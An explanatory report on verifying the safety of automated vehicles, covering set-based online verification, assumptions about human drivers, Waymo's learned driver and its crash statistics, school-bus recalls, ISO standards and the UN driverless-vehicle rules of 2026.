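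When someone breaks a rule, the program drops or loosens that rule for them. If a driver is doing 20 m/s where the limit is 50 km/h, it raises that driver's speeding allowance from 20 to 54 percent. The next prediction covers the driver's behaviour, but the current fail-safe trajectory assumed the driver would obey the old rule, so it may no longer be collision-free. The car looks for a new fail-safe trajectory, but there is no guarantee that one exists.

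Koschi's dissertation includes a method for limiting this risk during manoeuvres such as overtaking. It finds the last point from which the car can certainly go back and the first point from which it can certainly finish, even if others break the rules that the plan relied on. Between the two, a driver who breaks a rule could leave the car with no escape. A planner can penalise the length of this stretch to favour manoeuvres that keep it short.

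### What to assume of a human driver

The dispute over these methods is mostly about how much human behaviour a proof should cover. Under the safest assumption, that drivers may do anything physically possible, no plan for passing an oncoming car on an ordinary two-lane road could be verified. A car that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² crosses a 3.5 m lane in 0.94 s, and two cars approaching each other at 15 m/s each close 28 m in that time. The automated car would have to stop whenever anyone approached, which researchers call the freezing robot problem.

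At the other extreme, a planner can prepare only for what drivers will probably do, as game-theoretic planners do when they predict an equilibrium. This gives smooth and efficient driving, but the safety guarantee no longer holds once a driver departs from the prediction. If the forecast covers what drivers do in 999 of 1,000 encounters, a car with 200 encounters a day would meet an unforeseen move every five days on average. Most would be harmless, but the planner has no proof of safety for any of them.

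Koschi, Pek and Althoff take a middle course and have the car prepare for all lawful behaviour. That includes emergency braking and sudden lane changes, which are rare but lawful, but not someone driving through a town at 120 km/h. They also point out that courts use traffic rules to decide who is responsible for an accident, so a car's verification could be used to show that somebody else broke a rule.

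That argument is about blame more than harm. A driver who runs a red light can still kill the passengers of a car whose safety proof is correct. Pek and colleagues criticise RSS because drivers may not follow its common-sense rules, but drivers also break the Vienna Convention. Their method does cover a much wider range of behaviour than RSS, and it provides a list of rules that a regulator can read and change.

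The assumption can differ between road users. Pek and colleagues suggest letting the operator decide, for example by assuming near a school that any child may cross the road. In 3 s, a pedestrian assumed to move at no more than 2 m/s can cover 6 m, but one assumed to run at 5 m/s can cover 15 m, so the car has to slow down for people much further from its lane. This caution makes sense for pedestrians, who are badly protected and often break the rules, but assuming that every oncoming driver may swerve would bring traffic to a halt.

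### Less caution without a weaker guarantee

Some of the caution comes from the choice of emergency manoeuvre. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentle stop takes longer, so the prediction has to reach further ahead and the sets grow. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s stops in 1.9 s, during which the human driver in the example could reach any point on a 19 m stretch of road. At 4 m/s² the stop takes 3.75 s, and without a speed limit the stretch grows to 63 m. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, because harder emergency braking would let more plans pass but make the ride less comfortable on the rare occasions when the car uses it.

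Another way to limit caution is to plan everyday driving separately from the safety proof. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour supplies a normal trajectory and a fail-safe one, and only the fail-safe one has to pass the worst-case test. *SanDRA* (2025) does something similar for a planner based on a large language model. It uses the most likely trajectories of other vehicles to account for interaction and to rule out actions that would break traffic rules. It also computes fail-safe solutions in parallel and uses set-based prediction to determine which states are forbidden, so the guarantee still rests on the full set of predicted movements.

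The gatekeeper filter also reduces caution by switching to its backup as late as it safely can, and *VLM-CASE* does so by matching the braking it assumes to the road surface. But none of these methods makes the set of lawful moves smaller. If a human driver on the highway may lawfully accelerate and close the gap, a CAV on the ramp has to wait, even if almost every driver would let it in. Passengers may mind the caution less than engineers expect. In Pek's user studies with an adaptive cruise control system, the safety check made people feel significantly safer and more comfortable. But following a car is an easy test, and people stuck at the end of a ramp may feel differently.

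## A driverless fleet in public traffic and the rules for approving one

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries members of the public in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. Its planner is learned, and a separate component checks the trajectories, as in the online verification of Pek and colleagues. Pek and colleagues offer a proof, whereas Waymo's public case for safety is based on simulation, crashes per mile and an internal process for deciding when new software is ready.

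### A learned driver and a separate check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model, which the company adapts for three uses. The Driver chooses the car's actions, the Simulator generates traffic for training the Driver, and the Critic evaluates its driving.

Two parts of the model process sensor data. One combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and supports quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for rare scenes that require some understanding. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, this model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lanes past the fire are clear. A decoder then uses both outputs to predict how other road users will behave, map the road and generate trajectories.

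These networks are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" and trains smaller "student" networks to imitate them. The Driver also trains in the Simulator through reinforcement learning. After real trips, the Critic searches the logs for poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives, and the Driver trains on those.

The three components share one underlying model, which saves effort but could also give them all the same weakness. If the shared model has not learned what the flashing lights on a school bus mean, the Driver may fail to respond to them and the Critic may not flag the error.

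The onboard check sits outside this loop. Waymo calls it a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories the Driver's generative model produces. The layer can do this because the model outputs explicit objects and a road layout alongside its internal features. If a network turned camera images directly into steering commands, a checker would have no list of vehicles to compute gaps from.

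Waymo's post does not state the layer's model of motion, its assumptions about other drivers, its safety property or its time horizon. It also does not explain whether a rejected trajectory leads to braking, a new proposal or a stored backup plan, or how often the layer rejects one. Gravell, in *Waymo AI*, a personal write-up of the post, infers that the validator is "presumably not learned", which is plausible but a guess.

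The layer's independence is also uncertain. The decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the check uses some output from the network it is checking. If the sensor network fails to detect a pedestrian, the planner and the check may both miss them. Pek and colleagues' proof has the same weakness, but they state it as an assumption.

Waymo says that safety in its approach is "proven, not just promised", where "proven" means supported by evidence from testing and driving. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents Waymo's post as an attempt to build trust after several incidents in which pets died.

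### 271 million miles

Waymo publishes a regularly updated crash record online. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. Of these, 242 million were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta.

The crash counts come from reports that US companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Human crash rates vary widely by location. Human drivers are involved in 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles in San Francisco, but only 0.10 in Phoenix.

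The comparison also has to count crashes the same way for both groups. Suppose two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. An automated car that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both groups.

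The counts in the table are calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, both given on the page. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, and treat the human crash rate as known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
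| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The first interval is wide because it is based on only three crashes. If Waymo's true rate would produce an average of 8.8 such crashes over this distance, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three or fewer. Even at that rate, the reduction would be 85 percent. Chance cannot explain a difference this large, so any serious criticism has to be about how Waymo made the comparison.

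One weak point is that Waymo raises the human benchmark for crashes with any injury because it assumes that 32 percent of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall to about 696 crashes and the reduction to 74 percent. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries and airbags in this way, which if anything favours the human drivers.

The serious-injury count also depends on police reports that Waymo has to request. Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. If three such crashes were serious, the total would double to six and the reduction would be 90 percent. The count also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data would not list that vehicle either. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the count leaves out that crash.

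Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The raw crash list is public, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the analysis in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. But the company's own researchers did that work, and the page pools every software version since driverless service began, so it can't show whether the current version is better or worse than the last.

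Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

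The mix of crash types in Waymo's remaining crashes differs from that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 expected. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. These make up 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17 percent of the human benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers, notes that a crash type's share must shrink if its rate falls faster than the total. Front-to-rear crashes fell more slowly than the total, so their share grew.

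The figures do not separate crashes in which a robotaxi hit the car ahead from those in which another driver hit the robotaxi from behind, so we cannot tell from them how many a safe following distance would have prevented.

### How many miles a fatality claim needs

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. If human drivers are involved in $\lambda$ fatal crashes per mile, a fleet that is no better would complete $n$ miles without one with probability $e^{-\lambda n}$. To bring that probability down to 5 percent, the fleet has to drive

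$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round figure close to the US average, the requirement is 300 million miles. Waymo's 271 million would fall just short even with no fatal crashes, because a fleet with the human rate would have a 6.6 percent chance of driving that far without one. At 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the requirement drops to 250 million, and 271 million miles with no fatal crashes would be enough. Whether Waymo's mileage could be sufficient therefore depends on the human rate, which has to be measured on the same streets.

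A single fatal crash raises the requirement, even if another driver caused it. The table gives the distances for the rate of one per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Waymo includes fatal crashes in its count of three serious ones, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal.

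A fleet that is safer than human drivers may still fail the test. If its true fatal crash rate is half the human rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If its rate is a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74 percent.

Showing a lower fatal crash rate takes proportionally more driving. A fleet needs 3 billion miles without a fatal crash to show a rate ten times lower than the human one. It would need 90 billion to show that it meets the target set by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, one fatal crash per 30 billion miles. At 5 million miles a week, driving 3 billion miles takes more than eleven years, and driving 90 billion takes about 350. Even the 300 million miles needed to show a rate no higher than the human one take more than a year, and the company will have replaced the software by then.

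To help fill this gap, Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, substituting the Waymo Driver for each driver involved. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. The second result is more informative, because a car that never speeds or drives drunk will not start most such conflicts. However, the 82 percent figure depends on how faithfully the simulator models the other driver.

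Companies can also limit the harm if their safety claims turn out to be wrong by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as long as no bad surprises occur. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes this common practice and cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that such "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable, since any claim of very high dependability might be false. A small fleet gathers evidence slowly but exposes fewer people to an undiscovered fault.

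### School buses, closed lanes and police officers

Crash statistics miss dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus ahead has stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because of how its cars behaved around stopped school buses. Such a recall is usually a software update that does not require the cars to visit a workshop. On 6 November 2026, US regulators opened a query into whether the recall had worked.

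A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus at 10 m/s breaks the law and puts children at risk, but if no child steps out, it only adds a few crash-free metres to the fleet's mileage. A fleet can therefore have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still need a recall.

A proof of collision avoidance would do only a little better. Koschi's version of online verification places an imaginary pedestrian wherever a real one could be hidden, including in front of the bus. If that spot is 1.5 m from the car's path and a child walks out at 2 m/s, the child reaches the path in 0.75 s. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that time from 3.75 m/s, so the check would let it pass the bus slowly. If the engineer assumes a child running at 5 m/s, the permitted speed falls to 1.5 m/s. The law, however, requires the car to stay behind the bus, even when the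 road is visibly empty.

Engineers can add the law as a second property to prove:

$$\text{always}\;(\text{school bus ahead is signalling}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the car stays behind it}).$$

A planner that obeys this rule isn't hard to write or verify. Evaluating the rule's condition is harder, because a neural network has to determine from camera images whether the yellow vehicle is a school bus and whether its red lights are flashing. If the network misses the signal, the planner treats the condition as false and may drive past the bus without violating the property that was proved.

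Small error rates add up across a fleet. If the network misses one signal in 1,000 and the fleet meets 500 signalling buses a day, a robotaxi will pass a bus illegally every two school days on average. To show with 95 percent confidence that a repair has brought the error rate below 1 in 1,000, the fleet needs 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation, which takes six school days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 such encounters, which takes more than three school years.

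Further recalls followed in November 2026, over closed lanes and police hand signals. A collision check alone may not keep a car out of a lane closed by a row of cones. The check treats each cone as an obstacle, but the gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car, and the lane behind them may be empty for the next hundred metres. The check would then find no collision on any trajectory through the gap, as far ahead as it looks. Online verification already forbids the car to leave the road, so an engineer could immediately add a closed lane to the forbidden area, provided the software recognised the closure.

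Hand signals can do more damage because they may invalidate the assumptions behind a proof. Suppose a police officer at a junction stops the traffic that has a green light and waves the cross traffic through on red. A car that misunderstands the officer predicts that the cross traffic will wait, because it assumes that driving through a red light is unlawful. The officer has made it lawful, so the car may enter the cross traffic's path on a trajectory that has passed the check.

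California has also barred the company's cars from freeways. Waymo's crash record does not show whether that is reasonable, because it excludes freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison. The proofs for following and merging apply most directly on freeways, since there are few pedestrians and everyone moves in the same direction. But at a freeway lane closure, cars travel at high speed and must also follow a rule that a collision proof omits.

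### Standards written for software with requirements

Car makers have long used ISO 26262, an international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they could control it. They then set a safety goal, split it into detailed requirements, and link every requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and the test that confirms it. For an airbag controller, an auditor can trace the requirement "do not fire while parked" to particular lines of code.

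A trained network breaks this chain because millions of weights jointly determine how it responds to a school bus, and no single weight implements the requirement to stop. Training examples largely replace the specification, but they show what to do in particular scenes without stating a rule. Common measures of test quality also become uninformative. Auditors of ordinary software check what share of the code the tests have executed, but in a simple network a single image executes nearly all the code and reveals almost nothing about how the network will respond to the next one.

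The network may also cause a crash without any malfunction, for example by classifying a school bus as a lorry. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Manufacturers following the standard look for situations in which a fault-free system is still hazardous because its specification is incomplete or its sensors or algorithms are not good enough. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then make the known hazardous ones safe and search for unknown ones. A school bus that the software doesn't recognise is an unknown hazardous scenario until the first violation is reported.

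ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this thinking to machine learning. It requires safety requirements for the AI component, evidence that the training and test data cover the conditions the car will meet, and an argument that the remaining errors are tolerable. It also covers monitoring after release. For the school bus, a manufacturer would have to show how many buses the data contain, in what light and from which angles, and how often the network misses their signals. This restores some traceability, since a requirement can be linked to a dataset and a measured error rate, but the link is weaker than one to a line of code because it is statistical.

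BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* gives guidance for the whole vehicle, from design until after deployment. It applies to systems that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and to systems that don't need a person to take over within set conditions (Level 4).

Manufacturers combine these strands in a safety case. The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company divides hazards into groups and sets acceptance criteria for each group before it reviews the evidence. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a steering committee and a safety board that compare the remaining risk with targets fixed in advance. If the targets were set later, a company under pressure to launch could adjust them to fit the results.

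### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars. The rules are set out in two texts with much the same content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and the other countries recognise that approval. A Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. This second text has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

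UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the legal procedure for Regulation No. 185 takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest it can take effect is therefore about 30 January 2027.

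Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the draft's central principle, which is that the system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. UN News reports several requirements that manufacturers must meet to show this. They need an audited safety management system, which is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks over the whole life of the product. Their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. After launch they must monitor and report on the cars' performance, and every car must record safety-relevant data.

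The credibility criteria address simulator errors. Coarse time steps produced false crashes in Prebet and colleagues' simulator, but errors can also make a simulator miss crashes, and a manufacturer that relies on millions of simulated miles has to show that its simulator does not.

The safety case brings together claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The approval authority reviews it under Regulation No. 185, while a designated assessor may do so under the companion text, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The forum's report on its March 2026 session, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, describes the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

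UNECE does not list formal proof among its demands. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the companion text, names virtual, track and real-world testing as the three pillars of validation. A manufacturer may still use a proof as evidence for part of the argument. For example, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proof supports the claim that the car will not run into the vehicle ahead, if the proof's assumptions hold. Workshop tests can check the car's braking and response time, and traffic data can show how hard vehicles ahead brake, but the accuracy of the measured gap depends on the error rate of a trained network. With the proof, the assessor does not need to test the planner's logic, but most of the assessor's work is checking the assumptions.

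The drawback of a flexible rule is that "competent and careful" has no agreed numerical meaning. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea and presumes no approach better than another. The choice of approach affects the result. Waymo's public benchmark is the average of all human driving, including drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. If such drivers caused half of the serious crashes in the benchmark, careful drivers would have had about 29 over the same distance instead of 58. Waymo's three crashes would then be a 90 percent reduction, with a 95 percent interval reaching down to 70 percent. That would still be a good record, but a fleet only 30 percent better than average could fail the stricter standard.

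In simulated tests, Waymo already uses a stricter benchmark, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. It has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

The new rules address the school-bus problem more directly than a collision proof does, because manufacturers must also show that their vehicles obey traffic rules. Whether monitoring detects a violation after launch depends on what it measures. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission presented a study of possible warning indicators to the UN working group in October 2026. The study used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the car ahead identified the crash 88 percent of the time, and the time to collision did so 83 percent of the time. Both indicators would be useful for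 following and merging, but neither would detect a robotaxi passing a school bus if the road ahead of the robotaxi was empty.

The working groups have also begun to discuss learned systems. Japan proposed a review of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Its paper lists three concerns: it is hard to see how such a model decides, to reproduce its behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident. Japan wants to settle these issues before drafting any amendments.

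The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI that would cover data, training, testing and changes to the model. Manufacturers could then update a model without a new approval each time. Without such a system, a company that retrains its network often might always be waiting for approval. But a retrained network can lose an ability that the old one had, and a proof or a mileage record for the old weights does not apply to the new ones. The audit would therefore have to confirm that the company repeats the relevant tests after every update.

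In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and the conditions for driverless deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended.
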